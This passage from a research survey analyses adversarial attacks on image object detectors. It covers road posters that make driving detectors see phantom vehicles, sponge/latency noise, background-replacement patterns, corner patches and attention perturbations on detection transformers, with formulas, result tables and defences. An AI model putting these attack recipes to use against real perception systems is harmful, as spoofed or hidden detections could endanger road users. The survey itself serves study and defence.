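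Counting the boxes per image that match no object, at a fixed confidence threshold, would settle the matter. The count would cover clean images, random noise and each loss, and would be reported with the share of real objects still found. Such counts exist for unrestricted attacks on newer detectors. For example, *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows a driving scene for which YOLO26 returned 40 boxes instead of 7.

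### Counting false vehicles on an empty road

A later attack with printed posters provides the most direct evidence that changing the background alone can create false objects. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed AdvRoad, an attack in which a poster lying on the road makes a car's detector report a vehicle there. It targets 3D detectors, which use several cameras to estimate where objects are around the car.

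A generator network learns from more than 2,000 aerial photographs of roads to produce posters that look like road surface. During training, the attacker masks out the real objects, replaces the correct labels with a false vehicle at the poster's position, and minimises the detector's loss. The attacker then adapts the poster to the scene.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 images from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, and placed a digital 2 × 4 metre poster at two positions in each. The posters were 7 to 10 metres from the car and did not overlap any real object. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table gives the success rate for 2,000 attempts on each detector.

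| Detector and backbone | No poster | Random poster | Picture of a real vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin transformer | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

The "no poster" column shows how often a detection of a real object lay near the chosen spot by chance. Unlike a fall in mAP, the difference between this column and the last one can only come from objects reported at the poster. The random posters show that just covering a piece of road rarely creates a false detection. On BEVDet4D, however, a flat picture of a vehicle worked almost as well as AdvRoad, so creating a false vehicle does not always require an adversarial pattern.

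AdvRoad also worked with a printed poster, against a detector that Wang and colleagues had trained for their own camera. The poster produced a false vehicle in 170 of 344 cases in sunlight (49%), in 78 of 276 in shade (28%), and in 57 of 292 indoors (20%).

The results are a limited test of the 2018 claim. The digital tests counted any detection with confidence above 0.1, but a car's software might ignore detections with confidence that low. The success rate also counts at most one false object per attempt, so it doesn't show whether others appeared elsewhere. The poster is a strong, visible change to several square metres of road, whereas Li and colleagues used faint noise.

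*Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* (2025) describes a method that generates images of the bowel wall without polyps and steers them to trigger a polyp detector. On a public dataset, 18% of the images triggered a false detection with the smallest steering step and 95% with the largest, but larger steps also made the images less realistic. The images serve a defensive purpose as extra training examples of background. The detector trained on them did best with a medium step, at which 89% of the images triggered false detections.

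### Why the background is the easier place for false boxes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, counted the false boxes created by attacks that aim to slow detectors down and may change any pixel. On PASCAL VOC, COCO and BDD (driving scenes), more false boxes appeared on the background than on objects, and each background box took fewer altered pixels. The background also filled up first, starting with the plain borders that software adds to fit an image to the detector's input size. An attacker who can change only the scene in front of a camera cannot change those borders.

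The background also affects which false objects are easier to create. In four example images, the attacker tried to create false cars and false boats. Cars were easier to create on a racing track and boats on a beach, while neither was easier on an entirely black image. An attacker would therefore probably find it easier to create false pedestrians on a road than in the sky.

This asymmetry suggests a defence that trains the detector on images with noise mainly in the background. Wang and colleagues attack the objectness loss during training, as Choi and Tian did, but keep most of each object free of noise. The table compares the two methods on YOLOv5s. "Flooded" means that the detector is under the Phantom Sponges attack, and all values are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

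| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, flooded | BDD, clean | BDD, flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3 | 7.5 | 50.7 | 7.6 |
| Objectness noise everywhere (Choi and Tian) | 55.9 | 53.3 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| Objectness noise mainly on background | 68.9 | 61.3 | 34.6 | 25.1 |

On VOC, keeping noise off the objects preserved much more accuracy on clean images and gave better protection. On the driving scenes, the advantage was less than one point, and both methods lowered accuracy on clean images by about 16 points. Among the mask sizes tested on VOC, protection was best when the noise-free area was about 0.9 times the size of the object.

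### Confining the noise to the top and bottom of the image

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, comes closest to counting the false boxes caused by faint background noise. Their 2026 attack, Groundswell, trains one universal perturbation for driving scenes and keeps it out of a horizontal band across the middle of the image, where most vehicles appear. The attacker chooses what share of the objects the band should contain, and the band widens or narrows during training until it contains that share.

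The table compares noise over nearly the whole image with noise outside a band meant to contain 80% of the objects. It gives the number of candidate boxes that reach NMS and the share of the original objects that the detector still finds.

| Detector | Candidates, clean | Whole image | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 101 | 19,000 (18% found) | 13,000 (64% found) |
| YOLOv8s | 52 | 6,400 (21% found) | 4,400 (70% found) |
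| YOLO11s | 50 | 7,500 (9% found) | 6,200 (50% found) |

Keeping the noise out of the band preserved more than two thirds of the false candidates and at least three times as many real objects. (The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes Groundswell as preserving the original detections and cites the figure of 19,000 candidates, but at that setting the detector found only 18% of the objects.) The candidate counts are from before NMS, so the user would see fewer boxes. The perturbed areas still contain some objects, so the attack is mainly, but not purely, on the background.

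Phantom Sponges gets this result without a mask. It can change any pixel and protects the original detections through its loss. At one setting on YOLOv5s, it produced 13,300 candidates while the detector still found 63% of the objects, practically the same as Groundswell with the band. The mask's clear advantage was speed, since a round of training took about 50 seconds instead of 250.

The noise also hid objects that it did not touch. On driving images, a noise-free band of the width used in Groundswell contains just over 80% of the objects. If noise affected only the objects it touched, YOLOv5s should still have found at least that many, but it found 64%. Roughly one in six of all the objects therefore went undetected even though the noise did not touch them.

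## Hiding objects by changing only what surrounds them (Attack Anything, 2024)

Groundswell hid some objects that its noise did not touch, but only as a side effect. *Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) hides objects this way deliberately. It leaves every pixel of the objects unchanged and replaces the rest of the image with a learned pattern that makes the detector miss the objects. The small background patches of 2018, by contrast, were notable mainly for creating false detections. *Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a physical attack through the background, because sticking patches on objects one by one is laborious and works poorly on complex shapes.

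### One background for all images

The altered image is

$$x^* = x\odot M_{obj} + P\odot M_{bg}$$

where M_obj is 1 on the objects and 0 elsewhere, M_bg is the reverse, and P is the pattern. P takes the place of the background instead of adding noise to it, and its pixels can have any colour, so there is no budget ε. The attacker learns a single P from COCO's training images and then uses it for every test image. In each training image, the objects cover different parts of the pattern, so the attack cannot depend on any one area. Lian and colleagues compare this to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

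The attacker minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{obj} + \lambda L_{box} + \eta L_{smooth}$$

$$L_{obj}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}s_{j,i} \qquad L_{box}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}s_{j,i}\,(w_{j,i}+h_{j,i})$$

Here N is the number of classes the detector finds in the image, n_j is the number of boxes of class j, and s, w and h are a box's confidence, width and height. If the detector finds a cup with a score of 0.9 and three people with an average score of 0.5, L_obj is 0.7, so the cup counts as much as all three people together. The box term shrinks the boxes that remain. L_smooth, a version of the smoothness term that Thys and colleagues used for their patch, discourages abrupt changes because cameras capture them poorly.

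To improve transfer, the attacker can divide the pattern into squares like a chessboard. The attacker trains half of the squares on one detector while the others hold random values, and then trains the other half on a second detector. Extra weight in L_smooth blends the seams. (Lian and colleagues also count each pixel difference in both directions, but since (a − b)² equals (b − a)², this only doubles the weight of the term.)

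Attack Anything also proves that the optimisation converges under certain assumptions, such as a smooth loss. With a step size that shrinks as 1/√t, the smallest expected squared gradient over T steps falls at a rate of log T/√T. The proof shows that the pattern settles, but does not guarantee that it will hide anything.

### Nineteen detectors on COCO

Lian and colleagues computed a pattern on each of 19 detectors and tested every pattern on all 19. As a control, they replaced the background with random noise. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for six of the detectors. "Other patterns" gives the lowest and highest mAP under the patterns computed on the other 18 detectors.

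| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Other patterns | Own pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.479–0.565 | 0.261 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.661 | 0.574 | 0.537–0.558 | 0.360 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.590 | 0.474 | 0.379–0.452 | 0.385 |
| ATSS | 0.576 | 0.486 | 0.366–0.454 | 0.393 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.681 | 0.594 | 0.540–0.579 | 0.567 |
| SSD | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.243–0.259 | 0.252 |

YOLOv5x had the largest drop, losing 62% of its mAP. Several other scores stopped falling at about 0.25, and Lian and colleagues looked through the images to find out why. Most of the objects still detected were among other objects, such as people inside a bus or a phone held in front of someone. The attacker is not allowed to change the neighbouring objects either, so these targets keep much of their real surroundings.

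### An unfamiliar scene or an adversarial one

A detector might miss a dog on a patterned background simply because its training data had no such images. The random noise, which has no adversarial pattern, gives a first estimate of this effect. Noise alone accounts for 4% to 30% of the total fall in mAP on the six YOLO models and 45% to 87% on the other thirteen detectors. The YOLO models come from different software than the rest, so their design may not be the only reason for the gap.

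Noise is an imperfect control because a learned pattern is smoother and may look unfamiliar in a different way. Patterns computed on other detectors are a better control because they come from the same procedure and should look about as strange, but the attacker did not fit them to the detector under test. On YOLOv5x, none of the 18 patterns from other detectors brought mAP below 0.479, whereas the pattern computed on YOLOv5x itself brought it to 0.261, so most of that damage is adversarial in the strict sense. On the Swin-based detector, 13 of the 18 did more damage than its own pattern, so there is little sign that the optimisation found a weakness particular to that model.

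Replacing the background with noise can also make detection easier. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the mAP of YOLOv5n, the smallest model, rose from 0.280 to 0.312, while that of YOLOv5x barely changed (0.507 to 0.506). The noise removes clutter and gives the objects sharp outlines, which may help the detector place its boxes.

### Transfer, and the journal version

Lian and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers well between detectors, but they measure the drop in mAP relative to clean images. Transfer is much weaker when the drop is measured relative to random noise. The pattern made for YOLOv5x lowered that detector's mAP by 0.332 more than noise did, but lowered the mAP of the other 18 detectors by only 0.031 more on average. The pattern made for Faster R-CNN lowered that detector's mAP by only 0.089 more than noise did, and lowered the mAP of the others by nearly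 as much (0.072).

In physical tests, chessboard patterns from two pairs of detectors transferred better than patterns from a single detector. The comparison does not include a pattern trained on two detectors by the usual method of adding their losses, so the gain may come from using a second detector rather than from the chessboard.

The journal version, *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2027), appears in the January 2027 volume of *Neural Networks* and describes an attack that generalises across objects and models. The 2024 version also claimed that the attack generalises across tasks, and it included example images for classification, segmentation and pose estimation.

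### A bottle in front of a screen

For the physical experiments, Lian and colleagues filmed a bottle of cola in front of an LED screen that showed the patterns. They measured the share of video frames in which the detector found the bottle with a confidence of at least 0.25.

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Own pattern | YOLOv5n's pattern | FoveaBox's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 100% | 85.3% | 0% | 59.5% | 17.5% |
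| YOLOv3 | 100% | 46.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 2.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 43.3% | 13.8% | 91.4% | 0.5% |
| ATSS | 99.4% | 41.3% | 20.3% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Swin Transformer | 100% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 93.0% | 0% |
| SSD | 39.4% | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect is much stronger than on COCO, partly because the bottle stands alone. The clearest evidence of an adversarial effect comes from the Swin-based detector, which found the bottle in nearly every frame with noise but in almost none with its own pattern. For Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and ATSS, noise alone hid the bottle in more than half of the frames.

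How well a pattern transferred to other detectors depended heavily on the detector used to make it. FoveaBox's pattern hid the bottle from all 19 detectors in at least 82% of frames, while YOLOv5n's pattern hid it from Faster R-CNN less often than random noise did. The noise results are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests that the percentages come from a single clip of 150 frames. This is little footage, especially since neighbouring frames look much alike.

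YOLOv5 also missed a person, a car, a cup and three kinds of fruit in at least 95% of frames. The detector found the target in 57% of frames when the attacker left out the smoothness term, and in none when the attacker used it.

### The same pattern on the object and behind it

Lian and colleagues also rendered a car and a person in 3D against plain grey and turned each through 360 degrees, one frame per degree. They put the pattern on the object, behind it, or in both places. YOLOv3 found the car in every frame when the pattern was on the car and in none when it was behind the car. It found the person in every frame when the pattern was on the person and in 5% of frames when it was behind them.

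This result doesn't prove that the background is more vulnerable than the object, because the attacker optimised the pattern as a background. A fair comparison would also optimise a pattern for the object's surface. Attack Anything states in an appendix that background perturbations do more damage than those focused on objects, but the COCO results discussed there include no on-object attack.

The comparison with ACTIVE, a camouflage for the surface of vehicles, comes closer to testing object against background perturbations, although the two methods differ in much more than the region they change. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, ACTIVE hid the car more often on seven of ten detectors, and the background pattern hid it more often on two. Faster R-CNN, for example, found the car in 80% of frames with ACTIVE and 97% with the background pattern. The attacks tied on YOLOv5l, which found the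 car in every frame under both. ACTIVE did little to hide the person, but it was not designed for people.

None of these results shows whether a faint perturbation works better on the background than on the object. The pattern is plainly visible, covers everything except the objects and has no limit on its colours, so its success cannot be compared directly with that of noise of 8 brightness levels or a patch on 1% of the image.

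### A patch in the corner

A much smaller change to the surroundings can also disrupt detection. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) placed a 100 × 100 pixel patch near the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images, covering less than 6% of the area. They attacked one class at a time on YOLOv2, using only PASCAL VOC images in which no object of that class overlaps the patch. Before computing mAP, they removed any false boxes at the patch so that the attack could not lower the score by creating detections there.

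With a patch computed for each image, mAP fell from 76.0 to 55.4. A white patch, random noise and an out-of-context patch left it between 75.9 and 76.3. Since these controls did no harm and most of the scene stayed familiar, the drop must come from the adversarial pattern. AP fell from 83.3 to 48.0 for trains and from 75.1 to 40.9 for aeroplanes, but by only five points for dining tables. A single patch per class, tested on images outside its training set, lowered mAP about as much, from 76.9 to 56.2. On KITTI, such patches lowered AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

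Saha and colleagues call this a "blindness" attack, but the loss lowers only the probability of the chosen class, not objectness. As with the class-score patch of Thys and colleagues, the detector may therefore only mislabel the train, which would lower the AP for trains as much as missing it would. A version that lowered objectness instead reduced mAP to 58.5, which is better evidence of vanishing.

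The corner patch can also make a detector output a label the attacker chooses. Saha and colleagues took images without a given class and optimised the patch to make the detector output that class's label. When only detections with that false label counted as correct, the patch raised mAP from 0 to 18.6. Perturbations outside the objects can therefore cause miscategorisation as well as vanishing and fabrication.

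*Contextual Adversarial Attacks For Object Detection* (Zhang, Zhou and Li, 2020) presents CAP, an attack that targets context but can perturb the whole image, including the objects. It selects a region of context and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, lowers the object scores there and raises the background scores. Zhang and colleagues report that mAP and recall fell almost to zero on PASCAL VOC and COCO. The fall in recall shows that the detector stopped detecting the objects, but the test cannot show how much of the effect came from pixels outside them.

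### Training a detector to rely less on its surroundings

If the corner patch works through context, a detector that uses less context should resist it. Saha and colleagues tested this with a defence called Grad-defense. For each detection, they measure how strongly its confidence y depends on each position (i, j) of an intermediate feature map A with channels k, and reward the detector for keeping that influence inside the box B:

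$$\beta_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right| \qquad\qquad L_{grad}=-\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}$$

If 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, the loss is −0.7. Training lowers the loss towards −1, where all the influence comes from inside the box.

They compared this with several alternatives. One trains on images with an object pasted in from another photograph, to make the surroundings a less reliable clue. Another replaces the filters in the later layers with 1 × 1 filters, which stops the receptive field from growing further. The table gives mAP with and without the universal patches.

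| Detector | Clean | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Grad-defense | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Objects pasted into other scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| 1 × 1 filters in later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Penalty on gradients at the input pixels | 65.8 | 49.0 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.0 | 41.6 |

The role of the receptive field is clearest in the model with 1 × 1 filters. The patch had no effect on it, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 17 points. Saha and colleagues point out that a small fixed receptive field also makes large objects hard to detect. Grad-defense, which adapts to the size of each box, lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point, but it recovered only 8.6 of the 20.6 points lost to the patch.

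Adversarial training failed on both counts, even though the longer version ran for almost six days. Filtering the image helped only when the attacker didn't account for the filter. A blur raised the mAP under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but a patch trained with the blur lowered it to 53.3. A network trained to spot the patches recognised 98% of the original ones but under 6% of those optimised to fool it.

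All these tests used YOLOv2 with a patch in one corner, usually far from the target. Grad-defense also treats everything inside the box as the object. A detector trained this way could still rely on the background between an object's outline and the edges of its box, and the attacker in *Attack Anything* replaces that background too.

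## Comparing pixels inside and outside the box with one method (BlackCAtt, 2025)

*Attack Anything* and the ACTIVE camouflage change different regions, but they also differ in their patterns and training. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah et al., December 2025) makes a closer comparison by applying the same four simple changes to pixels inside a detector's box and to pixels outside it, then counting the effects on the detection.

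Their attack, BlackCAtt, needs only the detector's outputs. It changes only a small set of pixels that is enough to produce a given detection, and they restricted PRFA and Square Attack to the same kind of region. This region differs from PRFA's objectness region, which shows where an object is likely to be.

### Finding pixels that are enough for a detection

To find the set, Navaratnarajah and colleagues use ReX, a tool that hides parts of an image and checks whether the output stays the same. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe how it works for classifiers:

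1. ReX cuts the image into four random rectangles and queries the model with different combinations of them hidden.
2. It scores each rectangle's "responsibility" for the output. A rectangle that is enough on its own scores 1. If two rectangles are enough only together, each scores 1/2.
3. It cuts the rectangles that matter into four again, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
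4. It repeats the process from other random cuts, averages the scores and ranks all the pixels.
5. It starts again with everything hidden and reveals pixels in order of rank until the original output returns. The revealed pixels are the sufficient set.

For detectors, Navaratnarajah and colleagues use a version of ReX that takes the box into account.

The word "causal" comes from a formal theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. ReX treats each pixel as either visible or hidden, and the output as depending directly on all the pixels. Hiding a pixel is an intervention, so a pixel is causal if it belongs to a set whose visibility is enough to produce the output. "Causal" therefore describes the model's behaviour rather than the scene, and a patch of table can be a cause of the detection "cake" even if it has nothing to do with why a cake is there.

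### Why part of the set can lie outside the box

Two years earlier, the same research group had excluded such pixels when it adapted ReX to detectors. In *You Only Explain Once* (2023), Kelly, Chockler and colleagues kept every set inside its box because they assumed that the box contains all the information the detector needs. They also found sets that extended beyond the box hard to interpret.

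Without that restriction, the set included pixels outside the box for 62% of detections on YOLO11 and 63% on RT-DETR, a detection transformer. Navaratnarajah and colleagues report 75% for Faster R-CNN, but the percentages in their table add up to 106%, and scaling them to 100% gives about 70%. On average, 86% of the set's pixels were inside the box on YOLO11, 81% on RT-DETR and 88% on Faster R-CNN.

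Low-confidence detections depended more on pixels outside the box. On YOLO11, the share of the set inside the box rose from 53% for detections with confidence between 0.20 and 0.29 to 94% for those above 0.91.

Other experiments show that detectors use the area around an object. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) hid the background and gradually revealed it around the true box. Faster R-CNN and YOLO both did best with about 100 pixels of background on each side. *ContextShift* moved single objects into other photographed scenes, which raised the number of missed objects by 90% to 227% on five current detectors. In the least suitable scenes, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. The surroundings therefore seem to affect whether a candidate box forms at all.

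But some of the outside pixels may be a by-product of the search. ReX divides a rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels, so pixels on either side of the box's edge can have the same rank. It also doesn't remove revealed pixels that turn out to be unnecessary, and Chockler and colleagues describe the sets as only approximately minimal. Hiding the outside pixels again and re-running the detector would show which of them are necessary.

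### Four changes and three outcomes

Navaratnarajah and colleagues split each set of pixels at the edge of the detector's box. They then change one part in a single step by adding noise, blurring it, changing the pixel values or shifting the pixels. They sort the results into three outcomes: the detection disappears, its class changes, or a new detection appears.

In one example, changing a few pixels outside the box around a cake makes the detector no longer detect it, even though the pixels inside the box stay the same. The changed pixels lie within the receptive field and lower the cake's score. At a threshold of 0.25, the score has to fall by just over 0.05 for the detector to miss the cake if it starts at 0.30, and by just over 0.70 if it starts at 0.95.

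YOLO11's initial confidence was fairly low in two other examples. It detected a clock with a confidence of 0.49. Blurring or shifting the pixels outside the box, or adding noise to them, removed the detection, while changing their values only lowered its confidence. It detected a car with a confidence of 0.54. Adding noise either inside or outside the box removed that detection, while shifting the pixels changed the label to truck (inside) or bench (outside). Only 18% of the YOLO11 detections in the sample scored below 0.56, so these examples are easier to disrupt than most.

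The car also shows a problem with the third outcome. After a change to the pixel values inside the box, the detector returned two trucks at 0.35 and 0.31 and still found the car at 0.27. The trucks count as new detections, but they may be the same car with the wrong label. A "new detection" in these results is therefore not necessarily a false object on empty background of the kind Li and colleagues tried to create in 2018.

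### Results by region

On YOLO11, single-step changes removed the detection in 7.8% of cases inside the box and 3.3% outside. The outside changes were smaller by both L2 and LPIPS. The table gives the number of COCO images with each outcome, summed over the four changes, so an image can count up to four times. Because the samples differ in size, readers can use the numbers to compare regions but not detectors.

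| Detector | Removed: inside / outside | Class changed: inside / outside | New detection: inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | 2,946 / 1,252 | 1,545 / 589 | 2,856 / 2,708 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39 / 25 | 72 / 42 | 1,125 / 861 |
| RT-DETR | 59 / 38 | 325 / 158 | 1,454 / 1,113 |

If the YOLO11 percentages for removal use the same total as the other outcomes, the class changed in about 4% of cases inside the box and 1.6% outside, and a new detection appeared in about 7.6% of cases inside and 7.2% outside.

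Changing pixels inside the box was more effective at removing and relabelling objects than changing pixels outside it on all three detectors. However, the removal results for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR are based on few images, at most 18 for any one change. The region made much less difference for new detections, and almost none on YOLO11.

On YOLO11, all four changes produced between 658 and 744 new detections in either region, although blurring and shifting pixels are very different operations. The numbers may be this close because many images probably contain a candidate just below the threshold, which almost any disturbance could push over. Changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show how often this happens.

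### The two regions did not receive equal changes

The comparison uses the same operations in both regions but not the same number of pixels. Since 86% of the average YOLO11 set lies inside the box, the inside part is about six times as large as the outside part. The successful removals show a similar imbalance (the areas are presumably in pixels):

| Change on YOLO11 | Removals inside | Removals outside | Average area inside | Average area outside |
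|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1,241 | 337 | 5,083 | 1,150 |
| Noise | 865 | 358 | 3,771 | 990 |
| Shifted pixels | 543 | 303 | 1,758 | 883 |
| Changed values | 297 | 254 | 1,392 | 768 |

Altering pixels inside the box has a smaller advantage when the altered areas inside and outside are closer in size. Blurring inside the box removed 3.7 times as many detections as blurring outside it, but covered 4.4 times the area. Changing pixel values inside the box removed only 1.2 times as many, but covered 1.8 times the area. Much of this apparent advantage could therefore come from the larger area.

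The changes outside the box also had lower L2 and LPIPS scores partly because they covered a smaller area, which improves PSNR too. For noise, the area changed inside the box was 3.8 times as large as the area changed outside. This difference alone would make the L2 norm 1.95 times as large if every pixel changed by the same amount. The lower scores outside the box are therefore not evidence that background pixels are especially sensitive.

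The change per pixel may also have differed between the two regions. Blurring or shifting pixels alters a patterned shirt much more than a smooth wall. The amount of change is easier to match between regions with noise or changed pixel values.

The part outside the box may even be more effective per pixel than the part inside. It contains about a seventh of the set, yet its removal rate is more than two fifths of the rate inside. But success rarely grows in proportion to area, so a larger outside part might have been less effective per pixel. The detections with the most pixels outside also tend to be weak, which makes them easier to remove. On the other hand, 38% of the YOLO11 sets have no pixels outside the box. If the 3.3% removal rate includes these sets, the rate among the others would be about 5.3%.

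A fair test would use the same detections, change the same number of pixels inside and outside the box by the same amount, and compare detections of similar confidence.

### Why most single changes fail

Even inside the box, more than nine in ten changes left the detection in place. The changed pixels could still be important, because a set of pixels can be sufficient for a detection without being necessary. In one image, Kelly and colleagues found that a person's foot alone was enough for the detector to return "person". Blurring that foot in the full picture would leave the face and the rest of the body, which may also be enough.

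Such alternatives are common in classifiers. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched 3,923 images for non-overlapping sufficient sets, using the classifier ResNet-50. They found at least two in 92% of the images, and in 48% when each set had to give at least 90% of the original confidence. For a photograph labelled "tennis racket", one set lay on the player's shorts and gave slightly higher confidence than two sets that included part of the racket.

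Navaratnarajah and colleagues attack only one set per detection and suggest that undiscovered sets may explain many of their failed attacks. They propose using sets that are both sufficient and necessary, which *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls complete explanations.

A sufficient set can also be a poor guide to the original image because ReX tests it with the rest of the image hidden. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes that classifiers sometimes have very low confidence in such sets and that the masked images don't look like normal images.

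The rates are also low because the changes are simple. The full BlackCAtt attack adjusts the noise over several hundred queries, not counting those needed to find the set. One version adds noise to the highest-ranked pixels, and another concentrates it around 3 to 15 peaks. Both then search for weaker noise that still works. Under an L2 limit of 10/255, the first version removed 33% of YOLO11's detections, changed the class of 23% and added a new detection in 25% of cases. Unguided noise achieved each outcome in less than 0.1% of cases under the same limit. These attacks can use pixels from the whole set, both inside and outside the box, so the results do not show the effect of each region separately.

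Restricting an attack to the set clearly lowered its success rate in images with one detection, but not in images with several. In images with several, Sparse-RS removed a detection from YOLO11 in 13.0% of cases when it could change pixels anywhere in the image and in 13.1% when restricted to the set. BlackCAtt reached 16.0% under the same limit of 0.5% of the pixels. PRFA's rate of creating new detections rose from 5.4% to 11.5% when it was restricted to the set, while the rates for Square Attack and Sparse-RS fell slightly.

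### A box is not the outline of an object

A rectangle separates the two regions, but few objects are rectangular, so the region inside the box usually includes some background. A ball fills 79% of its box. A baseball bat 100 pixels long and 8 wide, lying at 45 degrees, covers 800 pixels, but its box covers about 5,830, so 86% of the pixels inside the box are background.

A change inside the box can therefore miss the object completely, and some of the removals inside the box may come from background pixels near the object. The region outside the box can contain other objects, such as the person holding the bat. It can also contain parts of the object itself, because the box is the detector's own estimate and can cut them off.

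The comparison therefore measures the effect of distance from the detection more than the difference between object and background. COCO's annotations would allow a more precise test because they include an outline of each object. COCO computes an object's area from this outline instead of its box, as *Efficient Graph-Friendly COCO Metric Computation for Train-Time Model Evaluation* (2022) explains. Researchers could use these outlines to divide each sufficient set into pixels on the object, background pixels inside the box, and pixels outside it. If blurring the background beside the bat removed the detection as often as blurring the bat itself, the higher rate inside the box would be little evidence about on-object attacks.

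## Letting the attack learn where to perturb a detection transformer (AFOG, 2025)

UEA, PRFA and LGP all fix in advance which parts of the image matter most. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces AFOG ("attention-focused offensive gradient"), which finds the useful pixels during the attack by learning a map of pixel weights together with the perturbation. AFOG was designed mainly for detection transformers, where the older ways of locating objects are harder to apply.

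### Why the older recipes do not carry over

UEA builds its map from RPN scores, and TOG's vanishing attack lowers the objectness of thousands of candidate boxes. According to *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, the original DETR predicts boxes directly, without anchors or proposals, so it has neither RPN scores nor objectness scores for candidate boxes. An attacker can raise the score of its "no object" class, but that score belongs to an object query and not to a fixed place in the image, so it does not provide a map of likely objects.

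An attacker can still estimate where the objects are with less computation by using the detector's output boxes, as in PRFA, or the strength of the backbone's features, as in OSFD. Both methods assume that the pixels worth changing are on or near the objects, an assumption that is weaker for a transformer because of how attention works.

In each encoder layer of DETR, every cell of the feature map produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. (These queries are different from the object queries.) The layer compares the query of cell t with the key of every cell s and turns the results into weights:

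$$Z_{ts}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ts}=\frac{e^{Z_{ts}}}{\sum_{r}e^{Z_{tr}}}$$

where d is the length of each list. The output for cell t is the average of all the values, weighted by A. A 640 × 640 image gives 20 × 20 cells, so each cell can draw on all 400 cells in a single layer.

Suppose the transformer compares a cell on a car with three other cells: another part of the car (Z = 4), the road (1) and the sky (0). The weights are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If a perturbation in the sky raises the sky cell's Z to 6, its weight rises to 0.88 and the weight of the other car cell falls to 0.12. The first car cell now contains mostly information from the sky, although no pixel of the car has changed.

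Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, used this effect in a patch attack. Their patch draws the attention of most cells to the cell it covers. A patch on 0.5% of the image could reduce DETR's mAP on COCO to less than 3%. They also found that ordinary gradient attacks mostly fail to exploit this weakness. In DETR's inner encoder layers, the gradient through the attention weights is typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values, so the attacker has to target the Z scores directly.

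Many later models limit the reach of attention. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) lets each query attend only to a few sampling points around a reference point. The queries then don't all attend to any one cell, so a single patch can no longer capture the attention of every query. DINO uses the same kind of attention.

### How AFOG learns its map

The attacker keeps two arrays of the same size as the image, a perturbation P and a map A, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

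$$x'_k=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x+A_k\odot P_k\right)$$

The clipping function Π and the limit ε of about 8 brightness levels are the same as in TOG. The map starts at 1 everywhere and P starts as random noise. Both then follow the gradient of the attack loss for ten steps:

$$A_{k+1}=A_k+\alpha_A\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right), \qquad P_{k+1}=P_k+\alpha_P\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_k}\right)$$

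The function Γ keeps only the sign, while σ normalises the gradient and so preserves the differences between pixels. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts both terms instead of adding them, which would reverse the attack under the losses as written.)

By the chain rule, if g is the gradient of the loss at a pixel of the altered image, the gradient for P is g · A and the gradient for A is g · P, as long as clipping does not interfere. The weight therefore rises where the current change helps the attack, fastest where the detector is most sensitive, and falls where the change works against the attack. The map thus restores the differences in gradient size between pixels that the sign steps discard. LGP does this with a hand-built heatmap whose weights are fixed.

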